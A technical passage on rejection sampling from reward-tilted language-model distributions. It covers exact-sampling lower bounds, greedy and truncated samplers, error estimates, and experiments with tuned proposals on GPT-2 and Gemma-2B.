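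In the one-in-a-million example at 1/β = 10, solutions must make up 2.155% of the output. No sampler can return a solution it hasn't drawn, so it must draw at least 0.02155 solutions per returned response on average, which takes an average of 21,552 draws. The cap on best-of-N follows from the same reasoning, with the fixed number N in place of the average number of draws.

The inequality is strict only if the sampler sometimes draws a member of A and keeps drawing. An exact sampler therefore reaches the minimum average number of draws if and only if it always accepts a response with the highest density ratio when it draws one. Ordinary rejection sampling with B = r_max does this. With a higher B, it sometimes rejects such a response, so a loose bound requires extra draws on average. How the sampler treats other responses does not affect the average, as long as its output stays exact.

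Pooling doesn't help a user who wants many responses to the same prompt. If the sampler never returns the same generated response twice, producing n exact outputs takes at least n times as many draws as producing one. This follows from the same comparison of solutions drawn with solutions returned.

Letac (1975), in *On Building Random Variables of a Given Distribution*, studied how to construct such stopping rules. Flamich (2025), in *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, credits him with the bound for samplers that return their last draw. Daniel Goc found the bound independently. In 2018, Jingbo Liu and Sergio Verdú proved an asymptotic version, which Goc and Flamich strengthen.

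A sampler could also read several responses and then return an earlier one, as best-of-N does. Goc and Flamich extend the theorem to this case, showing that the expected number of responses read is still at least exp(D∞). The proof is nearly the same, because a sampler can return the response at position n only if it has read that far. The bound therefore covers any procedure that generates complete, independent responses and returns one of them as an exact sample from the target. They conjecture that it also holds in a more general framework for non-causal sampling, where the choice may depend on later draws.

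One such sampler assigns each response a random time, which increases from one draw to the next by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1. It returns the response whose time divided by its density ratio is lowest across the infinite sequence, and this response follows the target distribution exactly. The sampler can stop once the current time divided by the largest possible density ratio exceeds the lowest value so far, because no later response can have a lower value.

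*Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (Hill, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) gives the distribution of the winner's position. In the one-in-a-million example, its formula puts the winner at position 465 on average. The sampler must still read at least 21,552 responses on average, because it can't rule out a better one any sooner.

The position of the chosen draw matters in data compression, where a sender and a receiver share the same random sequence and the sender transmits only that position. Even there, the lower bound that Hill and colleagues prove for any exact scheme implies that the average position is at least half of exp(D₂), or about 233 in the example. A language model user pays for every response read, so the relevant number for them is 21,552.

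### Greedy rejection sampling

The lower bound applies only to the average number of draws, and samplers with the same average can differ greatly in how that number varies. Prahladh Harsha and colleagues introduced greedy rejection sampling in 2007, also for data compression. Writing down the number k takes about log k bits, so they wanted to keep the logarithm of the number of draws small. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation*, describe the method as maximising the acceptance probability at each draw. Flamich and Theis extended it from discrete distributions to general ones.

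Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z be the density ratio. The sampler tracks the survival probability S, which is the probability that a run reaches the current draw, and the level L, which is the sum of the survival probabilities of all earlier draws. S starts at 1 and L starts at 0.

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Return y with probability (w(y) − L)/S, replacing negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1.
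3. If the sampler rejected y, add S to L. Then set S to the sum of π0(y) · (w(y) − L) over all responses whose density ratio is above the new L, and go back to step 1.

The earlier draws together can return a response y with probability at most L · π0(y). The greedy sampler keeps to this maximum for each response until it reaches its target probability. A response with a density ratio w(y) below L has therefore already reached its target, and the sampler rejects it from then on. A response with a ratio above L is still short of its target by π0(y) · (w(y) − L). These shortfalls add up to S, the probability that a run is still going, because those runs have to make them up.

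In the toy case, the density ratios are 0.46 for the curt response, 1.26 for the adequate one and 3.43 for the excellent one:

| Draw | Level L | Probability of reaching this draw | Keep curt | Keep adequate | Keep excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.464 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.321 | 0 | 0.814 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later | Above 1.32 | Falls by 10% per draw | 0 | 0 | 1 |

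About 68% of runs end at the first draw, so the median is 1, compared with 3 for the ordinary sampler. About 21% continue until they draw an excellent response, which takes ten more draws on average. The expected number of draws is 1 + 0.321 + 0.211 × 10 = 3.43, the same as before.

Flamich and Theis prove that this agreement is exact for every target. The expected number of draws is the sum of the survival probabilities, and the running total of that sum is the level L, which climbs until it reaches the largest density ratio. The equality condition above gives the same result. S is the base-model average of how far each density ratio exceeds L, counting responses below L as zero, so it can't be larger than the largest ratio minus L. A response with the largest ratio therefore always has a keep probability of 1.

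### The logarithm of the number of draws

The average logarithm behaves differently. Flamich and Theis prove that, for the greedy sampler,

E[ln K] ≤ KL + 1 + ln 2.

To see why, suppose that a run returns y at draw k, and let S_k be the probability of reaching that draw. The level before the draw is at most w(y), and the draw adds at most 1 to it. The new level is a sum of k survival probabilities, none of them smaller than S_k, so k · S_k ≤ w(y) + 1 and

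ln k ≤ ln(w(y) + 1) − ln S_k.

Averaged over runs, ln w(y) equals the KL divergence, because the output follows the target. Replacing w by w + 1 adds at most ln 2 to this average, because 1/w has an average of at most 1 under the target. For the last term, the probability that a run ends at a draw with S_k ≤ s is at most s, so the average of −ln S_k is at most the average of −ln U for a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, which is 1.

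The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, so the geometric mean number of draws is at most 2e · exp(KL), or about 5.4 exp(KL). For an ordinary sampler that needs many draws, the geometric mean is about 0.56 times the average, so it grows with exp(D∞).

In the one-in-a-million example at 1/β = 10, failures have a density ratio of 0.978 and solutions a ratio of 21,552. On the first draw, the greedy sampler accepts a failure with probability 0.978 and always accepts a solution. If it rejects that draw, the level is 1, failures have already received their full target probability, and the sampler accepts only solutions. Finding one then takes a million more draws on average. This happens with probability 0.02155, so the overall average is again about 21,552 draws.

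| Draws per response | Ordinary rejection sampling | Greedy rejection sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 14,900 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 64,600 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 99,200 | 768,000 |
| Geometric mean | 12,100 | 1.33 |
| Average | 21,552 | 21,552 |

When the KL divergence is 0.194 nats, the theorem limits the geometric mean to at most 6.6 draws. At 1/β = 20, the KL divergence is 13.77 nats and almost every returned response is a solution. The greedy sampler has no such advantage there, and both samplers need a median of about 690,000 draws.

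The contrast is larger in the 50-part example, where both samplers need 177 million draws on average. The median is about 180 draws for the greedy sampler and 123 million for the ordinary one. About 63% of the greedy sampler's average comes from the one run in ten million that continues until it draws a perfect response, which takes about 10¹⁵ draws.

Greedy sampling is faster, but its output is biased if users abandon slow runs, because those runs return the highest-scoring responses. In ordinary rejection sampling, the number of draws is independent of the response, so the runs that finish within a time limit still follow the target exactly. With a limit of 1,000 draws in the one-in-a-million example, the ordinary sampler finishes only 4.5% of its runs, but 2.2% of the responses it returns are solutions, which matches the target. The greedy sampler finishes 97.8% of its runs, but only 0.002%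 of its responses are solutions.

### What the greedy sampler has to know

The ordinary sampler does not need Z, but the greedy sampler does because it compares the density ratio itself with a level. To update the level, it also needs the total probability that the target and the base model each assign to responses whose density ratio exceeds the level. For a language model, this requires the upper tail of the reward distribution for the prompt.

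Flamich and Theis can calculate these quantities when the target and the proposal are both Gaussian, because the points above each level form a ball, and standard statistical functions give its probability. No such formula exists for the responses of a language model, so the user would have to estimate the quantities from draws. In the one-in-a-million example, estimating the base success rate to within about 10% takes around a hundred solutions, which requires about a hundred million draws. With that many draws, the ordinary sampler would return about 4,600 exact responses.

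A rough estimate of Z isn't safe to use. A user who estimates Z from a thousand draws will almost certainly see only failures and conclude that Z = 1, and the greedy sampler will then return its first draw every time. Using the highest reward seen so far as the bound is the same mistake. An error in Z in either direction changes the output distribution, whereas a bound B that is too high only increases the number of draws.

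For a filter, the two samplers are identical, so the greedy rule needs no extra information and gains nothing.

### What the bound leaves open

Goc and Flamich's theorem holds for every target and proposal and needs no unproven assumption, but it counts only independent draws from a fixed proposal. In 2020, Eirikur Agustsson and Lucas Theis published a separate result about computation in general. It assumes RP ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Under this assumption, there are distributions for which any general-purpose method needs an amount of computation that grows at least as fast as exp(KL).

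Neither result implies the other. The hardness result applies to methods that use the internal structure of the distributions, but only in some worst cases, and its scale can be far below exp(D∞), as in the one-in-a-million example. Flamich and Theis asked in 2023 whether a general method for their compression problem could run in time proportional to exp(KL). Goc and Flamich's theorem rules this out for samplers in their class, and they add that the running time of every general method known by 2024 grows with exp(D∞).

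A sampler can get around the bound by changing the proposal, since the density ratio depends on it. After a few rejections, the greedy sampler accepts only responses above the current level, so it can safely narrow the proposal to a region that contains them. Flamich and Theis test this idea on one-dimensional Gaussian targets, where the number of draws appears to grow only in proportion to the KL divergence. They checked the method numerically but did not prove it correct. In the one-in-a-million example, a user who had a model that produces only solutions could switch to it after the first rejection and would then need just one more draw.

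A sampler can also avoid the bound by using the problem's structure. Flamich gets exponentially faster samplers for some distributions, including ones on a line whose density ratio has a single peak, by repeatedly splitting the line and searching the more promising parts. Text has no comparable ordering, but a language model does provide the probabilities of partial responses. The theorem also doesn't apply to a sampler that tests the independent parts of a response separately, because such a sampler combines pieces of different draws.

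The proof also requires exact output. If the user tolerates a small error, the sampler can return the response with the highest density ratio less often than the target distribution does, or never. In the one-in-a-million example, always returning the first draw changes the probability of any event by at most 2.2 percentage points.

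## Accepting a small error: when exp(KL) becomes the right scale

The 2.2 percentage points are a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. A user who tolerates a small distance from the target can set the envelope constant M below the largest density ratio. In the Gaussian example, where no exact sampler exists, about 400 draws then bring the distance down to 0.01. The number of draws depends on how the density ratio varies across target responses. On a logarithmic scale, the number of draws is close to exp(KL) only if the ratio is also close to exp(KL) for nearly all of those responses.

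### Capping the density ratio

Let w(y) be the density ratio of a response y. Truncated rejection sampling is the ordinary loop with an M that some ratios exceed. It draws y from the base model and keeps it with probability

min(1, w(y)/M).

Eikema and colleagues proposed this sampler for text in 2021 as Quasi Rejection Sampling. A user who works with rewards doesn't need to know Z, because choosing a bound B below the reward ceiling sets M to exp(B/β)/Z, and the sampler clips the reward at B.

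A single pass returns y with probability π0(y) · min(1, w(y)/M), which equals

min(π_β(y), M · π0(y)) / M.

The output therefore follows the target cut off at M times the base probability, and then rescaled. Let X(M) be the amount that the cut removes, meaning the sum of π_β(y) − M · π0(y) over all responses with a ratio above M. What remains adds up to 1 − X(M), so the acceptance rate is (1 − X(M))/M and the expected number of draws is

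n = M / (1 − X(M)).

Rescaling divides every remaining probability by 1 − X(M), so a response with a ratio of at most M gets at least its target probability. Only responses with a ratio above M can fall short. The total variation distance is the sum of all shortfalls, so it cannot exceed the total target probability of those responses:

error ≤ target probability that w > M.

This is the main theorem of Eikema and colleagues. The right-hand side goes to zero as M grows, even if the ratio has no maximum.

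The same argument gives the exact error. A response above the cap ends up with probability M · π0(y)/(1 − X(M)) = n · π0(y), so the error, which is the total shortfall, is X(n). In the toy case with B = 1, n is 1.61 and the error is 0.18.

No sampler that returns one of its own independent draws can have a smaller error than truncated rejection sampling with the same average number of draws. Goc and Flamich show in their proof that a sampler that averages n draws can't make any set of responses more than n times as likely as under the base model. Its output must therefore fall short of the target by at least X(n) in total, an inequality that Block and Polyanskiy prove for any output distribution whose density ratio to the base model stays below n. Truncated rejection sampling reaches this minimum exactly.

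Block and Polyanskiy's own sampler discards every response with a ratio above M instead of capping the ratio. This simplifies the analysis but requires slightly more draws and produces a larger error. It also makes the KL divergence of the target from the output infinite, because some target responses can no longer occur.

### The capped Gaussian reward

With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, a response with reward r has a density ratio of exp(2r − 2), so a cap at reward c corresponds to M = exp(2c − 2). The KL divergence is 2 nats.

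| Cap on the reward | M | Expected draws | Bound on the error | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.4 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | 0.16 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 403 | 407 | 0.023 | 0.0098 |
| 5 | 2,981 | 2,982 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 22,026 | 22,027 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |

At M = exp(KL) = 7.4, the cap is at the target's mean reward and affects half of the target. The error is 0.27, which few users would call small. The log density ratio has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 under the target, so raising the cap by one standard deviation multiplies the number of draws by about 7.4. Raising it by two standard deviations reduces the error to 0.01. Discarding responses with a reward above 4 instead of capping them takes 413 draws and gives an error of 0.023.

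Capping at 4 also guarantees that no event is more than 407 times as likely in the output as under the base model, while the uncapped target has no such limit.

Eikema and colleagues tested the method on their two Poisson distributions, whose ratio has no upper bound. They made five runs of ten million draws each, with M between 0.5 and 4. At an acceptance rate of 0.25, the error was below 0.0001. This agrees with the theorem, because at M = 4 the ratio exceeds the cap only at counts of 26 or more, which have a total probability of 0.00008 under the target.

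### When a small error saves little

The Gaussian example responds well to truncation because the target has little probability far above its typical density ratio. A rare high score behaves differently. In the one-in-a-million example at 1/β = 10, solutions make up 2.155% of the target, and with n draws on average the smallest possible error is

0.02155 − n/1,000,000.

A single draw has an error of 0.022. Halving that error takes about 10,800 draws, half as many as exact sampling needs. Each additional draw reduces the error by the same amount, about one-millionth, so no choice of M removes most of the error with only a small fraction of the draws.

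The total variation distance also does not measure how valuable the missing responses are. The single draw is within 0.022 of the target, yet it almost never returns a solution. Truncation always removes probability from the responses with the highest rewards, and those responses may be the reason for tilting the model. Losing them is an advantage if the reward model scored them highly by mistake.

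For a filter that the base model passes with probability p, the error after n draws is 1 − np. If a user makes half as many draws as exact sampling needs, half the responses fail the filter. For a filter, exp(KL) already equals the number of draws exact sampling needs, so neither tolerating an error nor replacing D∞ with KL saves anything.

With exponential tails, a small error can take few draws or very many, depending on 1/β. When the tail rate θ is 1 and 1/β = 0.5, the smallest error for n draws is 1/(4n), so 25 draws reduce it to 0.01. At 1/β = 0.9, the error falls only as n^(−1/9), and reaching 0.01 takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ draws. The value of exp(KL) is 1.36 in the first case and 810 in the second.

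Accepting a small error helps with long responses and additive rewards, because the log density ratio then concentrates around the KL divergence. In the 50-part example, capping the ratio at its value for a response with 42 correct parts reduces the number of draws from 177 million to about 60,600, with an error of 0.017.

### Estimating the error from draws

A user has to know the error to choose a sensible M. Eikema and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling from a batch of proposal draws. The average of exp(r/β) over the batch estimates Z, which gives an estimated density ratio for every draw. Weighting each draw by its ratio then gives estimates of the error and of the target's probability of a ratio above M. The unweighted average of the keep probabilities gives the acceptance rate. One variant of their method picks M automatically to meet a limit on the number of draws.

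The acceptance rate is easy to estimate because it is the average of numbers between 0 and 1. The error is harder to estimate because the weights depend on responses that may be missing from the batch. In the one-in-a-million example at 1/β = 20, a batch of 1,000 draws almost always contains only failures, so the estimated error of returning a single draw is zero, while the true error is 0.998.

Chatterjee and Diaconis study how many draws such weighted averages need, and their result is the usual source of the claim that exp(KL) samples are enough. It concerns a number computed from all the draws together, where a sampler has to return one of them. Suppose that a user wants the target average of some quantity f, such as the length of a response, and estimates it as the average of w · f over n draws. If n = exp(KL + t) for a positive t, the expected error of the estimate is at most

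‖f‖ · [exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > KL + t/2)],

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target and P is a probability under the target.

Their lower bound uses the constant function f = 1. The estimate is then the average ratio, which should equal 1, and for a tilt it is the estimated Z divided by the true one. If n = exp(KL − t), the chance that the estimate reaches even 1 − δ is at most

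exp(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds are useful only if, under the target, the log ratio is rarely far from its mean. Then most of the average ratio comes from responses with a ratio around exp(KL). The base model produces these about once in exp(KL) draws, so a much smaller batch usually contains none and underestimates Z. If the log ratio varies by about s around its mean, exp(KL − O(s)) draws are too few and exp(KL + O(s)) are enough, where O(s) is some multiple of s.

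The theorem gives a scale more than a usable number. In the Gaussian example, t = 9.2 corresponds to about 74,000 draws, and the error bound is still 0.31‖f‖. Chatterjee and Diaconis remark that they did not try to find optimal error bounds.

Most users don't know Z, so they divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this changes the conclusion little. Their counterexample shows how the estimate fails. The user takes exp(KL − t) draws and estimates the share of the target with a log ratio of at most KL − t/2. With probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2), the batch contains no response above that level, so the estimate is exactly 1. If the log ratio concentrates near KL, the true share is close to 0.

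Estimating the probability of a rare event A under the target with small relative error takes more draws, about exp(KL), where KL is now the divergence from the base model to the target conditioned on A. In the one-in-a-million example, the target and the base model are the same distribution once conditioned on solutions, so this KL divergence is log(1,000,000) at every temperature. Estimating the share of solutions therefore takes on the order of a million draws, even at 1/β = 10, where the KL divergence of the whole target is 0.194 nats.

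### Closing the gap around exp(KL)

Chatterjee and Diaconis leave open what happens between exp(KL − O(s)) and exp(KL + O(s)). Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, settle it for a sequence of increasingly difficult problems. Their subject is the estimation of small probabilities in reliability engineering, but the argument uses only the density ratio. In the notation used here, the estimated Z divided by the true Z converges to 1 if and only if

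w(Y)/n → 0,

where Y is a draw from the target and the convergence is in probability. In other words, for every constant c > 0, the target's probability of a ratio above c · n must go to zero. With M = c · n, this is also the probability that bounds the error of truncated rejection sampling. Estimating Z and drawing one nearly correct sample therefore become feasible at the same scale.

For additive rewards, the log ratio under the target is roughly Gaussian, with mean KL. With n = exp(KL) samples, the ratio therefore exceeds n on about half of the target's probability, and the estimate of Z does not converge. Adding a fixed number of standard deviations to the exponent isn't enough either, because a Gaussian always has some probability beyond them. Beh and colleagues prove that the extra term in the exponent has to grow faster than the standard deviation.

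They also give a condition that needs no assumption about the shape of the log ratio. The estimate converges whenever the ratio of log n to the KL divergence goes to infinity. This condition requires many more than exp(KL) draws.

*Beyond exponential tilting* applies the criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis to problems in which Gaussian noise of decreasing strength pushes a system past a fixed threshold. The proposal shifts the noise towards the most likely way of crossing the threshold. The number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as the inverse square root of the noise strength, so noise that is 10,000 times weaker requires about 100 times as many samples. The KL divergence and the variance of the estimate give the same growth rate here, and the KL calculation needs fewer assumptions.

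### One sample from the KL divergence alone

A user often knows the KL divergence, for instance from a tuned model's training log, but not the distribution of the density ratio. Block and Polyanskiy find that in that case about exp(KL/ε) independent draws guarantee an error of at most ε. The ε is in the exponent because the KL divergence is an average, so a share ε of the target can have a log ratio as large as KL/ε and still contribute only KL to that average.

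The proof needs one extra step, since log ratios can be negative. The expression w · log w − w + 1 is never negative, and its average over the base model is exactly the KL divergence. Where w exceeds M, the expression is at least w · (log M − 1). Averaging w over those responses under the base model gives their probability under the target, so

target probability that w > M ≤ KL / (log M − 1).

The right-hand side equals ε when

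M = exp(1 + KL/ε).

Block and Polyanskiy's theorem has 4 · KL/ε in the exponent because they simplify the last steps of the proof to cover many divergences at once. The 4 raises the number of draws to the fourth power, but their summary leaves it out.

The proof that the bound is nearly tight uses a target with one rare event, which has probability 2ε under the target and ε/n under the base model. A rule that picks one of n draws can raise the event's probability to at most n · ε/n = ε, so its error is at least ε. The KL divergence of this target from the base model is roughly 2ε · log(2n), so n is about exp(KL/(2ε))/2.

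The 2 in that exponent comes from the choice of 2ε and can be brought close to 1. Take a KL divergence of 1 nat and an error of 0.05:

- If the event has a target probability of 10%, its base probability is 1.8 in a million, and the error stays above 0.05 until the sampler makes about 28,000 draws.
- If the event has a target probability of 5.5%, its base probability is 2.6 in ten billion, and the sampler needs about 19 million draws.
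- The general guarantee, exp(21), is 1.3 billion.

For comparison, exp(KL) is 2.7. These targets have the same form as the one-in-a-million example but use different numbers, so a rare high score is close to the worst case for a given KL divergence.

In this construction, the target changes with n. Block and Polyanskiy also give a fixed target and base distribution for which the error falls barely faster than 1/log n, so squaring the number of draws only about halves the error.

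A Rényi divergence D_α of order α > 1, when finite, gives a far better guarantee than KL. The average of w^(α−1) under the target is exp((α − 1) · D_α), so by Markov's inequality M = exp(D_α) · ε^(−1/(α−1)) keeps the error below ε. At order 2, the number of draws grows as 1/ε instead of exponentially in 1/ε. As α goes to infinity, the formula becomes exp(D∞), the number of draws exact sampling needs. For the Gaussian reward and an error bound of 0.023, the order-2 guarantee requires M = 2,400 and the KL guarantee requires M = 4 × 10³⁸, while the table above shows that M = 403 is enough.

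### Fixed budgets

The counts so far are averages, but many systems generate a fixed number of candidates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a truncated sampler that makes at most N attempts and returns one more base-model draw if all of them fail. The error then has two sources, the target's probability above M and the chance of running out of attempts:

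error ≤ P(w > M) + (1 − a)^N,

where a is the acceptance rate of the truncated sampler. With the Gaussian reward capped at 4, a budget of 1,900 draws runs out about 0.9% of the time. Together with the actual truncation error of 0.0098, that keeps the total below 0.02.

For fixed M, the probability of running out of attempts falls exponentially with N. The truncation term depends on M and the tail of the density ratio, so more attempts at the same M don't reduce it.

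Huang and colleagues avoid large density ratios by changing the target distribution. They replace the KL penalty in the objective with a chi-squared penalty, half the base-model average of (w − 1)². The optimal density ratio is then (r − λ)/β wherever this is positive and zero elsewhere, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.1, solutions become 11 times as likely, so an exact sampler needs 11 draws on average instead of 21,552. However, β now weights a different penalty, and the same value shifts much less probability to solutions.

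They compare this with the ordinary tilt, which they say requires about exp(R/β) draws to simulate by rejection sampling when rewards lie between 0 and R. That is the range bound, so the actual number of draws can be far lower.

If a user cares only about the average reward, and not about matching the target distribution, best-of-N may be enough. When any of the N draws would have passed the truncated test, the best draw scores at least as high as the one the sampler would have returned. With a perfect reward model, Huang and colleagues' bound on the loss of average reward shrinks roughly as exp(D₂)/N. With an imperfect one, the bound has a second term that grows as √N, because a larger batch contains more responses that the reward model overrates.

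*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines samplers that apply the test token by token. These need an estimate of each unfinished response's value, which is the average of exp(r/β) over its possible completions. If the values are exact, the output distribution is exact too, and the number of draws needed depends on the largest ratio at a single step. Small errors in the values can add up over a long response. In the paper's example, the base model writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the target forbids *c*. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The error in the output distribution is then about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters and 0.55 for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this error grows at least as the square root of the length until it reaches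 a constant. Testing whole strings avoids the error, but takes 4 × 10¹⁷ draws at 100 letters.

### Which count answers which question

Each formula measures a different quantity, so the formulas give very different numbers on the two running examples. The table uses a tolerated error of 0.01 wherever a single response may be approximate.

| Question | Draws | Gaussian reward, β = 0.5 | One in a million, 1/β = 10 |
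| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One exact response | exp(D∞) | infinite | 21,552 |
| One approximate response, tail of the ratio known | n with X(n) = 0.01 | about 400 | 11,552 |
| One approximate response, only D₂ known | exp(D₂)/0.01 | 5,460 | 46,500 |
| One approximate response, only KL known | exp(1 + KL/0.01) | 2 × 10⁸⁷ | 700 million |
| An average over the target, if the log ratio concentrates | exp(KL), plus a margin | 7.4 | 1.2 |
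| The target's share of a rare event, to relative accuracy | exp(KL) of the target conditioned on the event | 37,000 (rewards above 4) | 1,000,000 (solutions) |

The guarantees that use only D₂ or KL have to hold for every target with the same divergence, so they can require more draws than an exact sample does, as both do in the last column. Neither example meets the condition on the row for averages. In the Gaussian example, the log ratio varies by as much as its mean. In the one-in-a-million example, the log ratio is near 10 on 2.2% of the target and near zero on the rest, so exp(KL) draws miss every solution.

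## Acceptance rates measured on language models, and what a closer proposal changes

The expected number of draws is the largest ratio of target to proposal probability, so it depends on both distributions. Replacing the base model with a proposal closer to the target can cut this number by orders of magnitude. The output stays exact as long as the acceptance test corrects for the new proposal.

If q is the new proposal, the sampler draws y from q and keeps it with probability

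π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / (C · q(y)),

where C is at least as large as π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / q(y) for every response. If q is the base model, C is exp(B/β) and this is the familiar test on the reward. With any other proposal, the user also needs the probability of each response under both models, so every draw takes a pass through the second model, and an interface that returns only text isn't enough.

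In the one-in-a-million example at 1/β = 10, solutions make up 2.155% of the target, and an exact sampler that draws from the base model needs 21,552 draws on average. If a fine-tuned model solves the problem 2% of the time and keeps the base model's relative probabilities among solutions and among failures, the largest density ratio is 0.02155/0.02, and a sampler that draws from the fine-tuned model needs 1.08 draws on average.

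### How a closer proposal can raise the cost

A fine-tuned model rarely keeps those proportions. Suppose that a tenth of the base model's solutions use an unusual method, and that tuning makes this method a hundred times rarer and raises the usual method to 2.155% of the output. The unusual solutions should make up 0.2155% of the target, but the tuned model produces them once in a billion draws. An exact sampler now needs 2.16 million draws, a hundred times as many as with the base model, even though the KL divergence of the target from the proposal has fallen from 0.194 nats to 0.029.

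Reinforcement learning does little to prevent this. Its objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the tuned model from the target. That divergence is an average over the tuned model's own responses, so responses it has stopped producing hardly affect it. In the example the divergence is 0.0023 nats, which puts the objective within 0.0003 of its maximum. If the tuned model stopped producing the unusual solutions, the objective would barely change, but no exact sampler could use the model as a proposal.

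The ratio can also be unbounded when no response is missing. In the Gaussian example with β = 0.5, the target's rewards have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Consider proposals that match the base model at each reward level and differ only in how often each level comes up:

- With mean 2 and standard deviation 1.1, the largest density ratio is 1.1, so an exact sampler exists and needs 1.1 draws.
- With mean 2 and standard deviation 0.9, the KL divergence is only 0.012 nats, against 2 nats for the base model, but the ratio grows without limit in both tails.

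A proposal should therefore be somewhat wider than the target, as in Flamich and Theis's compression example.

Longer responses make the problem worse, because the ratio of base to tuned probability is a product over tokens. Even if the tuned model never gives a token less than 95% of its base probability, that ratio could reach 169 over 100 tokens and 1.4 × 10¹¹ over 500. Few responses would come near these values, but a valid C has to be at least as large as the ratio for every possible response.

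Mixing the base model into the proposal limits the number of draws needed when the tuned model is a poor proposal. If the sampler draws from each model half the time, the proposal probability of every response is at least half its base probability, so the expected number of draws is at most twice what the base model alone would need. In the example with the unusual solutions, the mixture needs about 42,700 draws instead of 2.16 million. If the tuned model is a good proposal, the mixture needs at most twice as many draws as the tuned model alone.

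### GPT-2 with tuned and prompted proposals

In 2021, Eikema and colleagues tested several proposals with their truncated sampler, Quasi Rejection Sampling, on GPT-2 small, a model far weaker than current ones. One target was GPT-2's distribution conditioned on the text containing the word "Wikileaks". Sampling from GPT-2 and rejecting texts without the word is exact, but it accepts only about 1 draw in 10,000.

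They compared this filter with two kinds of proposal. One was a version of GPT-2 that Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues had previously fine-tuned towards the same target. The other was GPT-2 itself after one of five prompts, such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:". In both cases the test divides by the proposal's probability, which corrects for the tuning or the prompt. From a million draws per proposal, they estimated the total variation distance from the target at a range of acceptance rates. Some prompts worked much better than others. The fine-tuned model was the best proposal, reaching a very small error at a higher acceptance rate than the plain filter.

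The second experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The target was the distribution closest to this model in which every biography is about a scientist and half are about women. This is a reward tilt with two 0/1 features, one for scientists and one for women, each with its own weight. The proposal was again a model tuned towards the target:

| Share of biographies | Base model | Tuned proposal | Sampler at acceptance rate 0.1 | Sampler at acceptance rate 0.001 |
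| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About scientists | 1.8% | 69.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| About women | 7.5% | 27.3% | 44.8% | 49.5% |
| About women scientists | 0.14% | 19.6% | not given | not given |

At an acceptance rate of 0.1, the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27, although the shares already looked good. If the tuned model had kept the base model's proportions within each group, an exact sampler would have needed only 0.5/0.196 = 2.6 draws per accepted sample. The error at ten draws per accepted sample means that at least 27% of the target's probability is on biographies that the target makes more than ten times as likely as the proposal does. Tuning had therefore changed which biographies of scientists the model wrote, as well as how many.

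The base rates also determine how many draws exact sampling needs without the tuned model. The share of women scientists has to rise from 0.14% to 50%, a density ratio of about 357, while the ratio for other scientists is about 30. An exact sampler that draws from the base model therefore needs about 357 draws, fewer than the 1,000 that the tuned proposal took for its nearly perfect result, so the base model is the better choice here for exact samples. The tuned proposal is better for a user who accepts approximate samples, because with only ten draws per response the smallest possible error from the base model is 0.82, against 0.27 from the tuned one.

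A third experiment generated paraphrases. The target was GPT-2 conditioned on high similarity to a given sentence, and the proposal was a model that translated a German version of the sentence back into English. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000, the estimated error was 0.20 for one sentence, 0.42 for another and near zero for a third. Even the near-zero estimate may be too low, because the translation model chose only among its 30 most likely tokens at each step and so could never produce many of the paraphrases in the target. Eikema and colleagues prove that the error then cannot fall below the target probability of the missing responses. An estimate computed only from the proposal's draws also leaves those responses out of Z, so it can go to zero while the true error does not.

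### Training a proposal for a filter

GUARD, a method from Kim and colleagues (2024), trains a proposal model to imitate the gold model, which is the base model conditioned on passing a test, and then samples from the proposal until a response passes. One test required Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to write a 30-token text containing "amazing". The other required GPT-2, tuned on short stories, to continue a story with a sad opening so that a classifier scored the last sentence above 0.98 for positivity.

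| | "Amazing" | Happy ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate of the base model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Draws per response | 435 | 200 |
| Acceptance rate of the trained proposal | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Draws per response | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Draws used in training | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Counting draws alone, training pays for itself after about 1,850 responses for the first test and 7,600 for the second.

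The training method, distributional policy gradient, minimises the KL divergence of the gold model from the proposal. Unlike the reinforcement-learning objective, this divergence becomes infinite if the proposal gives zero probability to a response that the gold model can produce. Training starts slowly when the base model's responses almost never pass, because the draws contain few examples to learn from. Kim and colleagues therefore start with 10,000 draws from the base model, prompted to include the word, and tune the proposal on the ones that pass.

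GUARD's output always passes the test, but it doesn't follow the gold model exactly. The sampler checks only whether a response passes, and does not divide by the proposal's probability. Two passing responses therefore keep the proportions that they have under the trained proposal. If training made one of them half as likely relative to the other, it is still half as likely after filtering, however many draws the sampler rejects. The divergence splits into two parts:

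KL(gold ‖ proposal) = KL(gold ‖ output) − log(acceptance rate).

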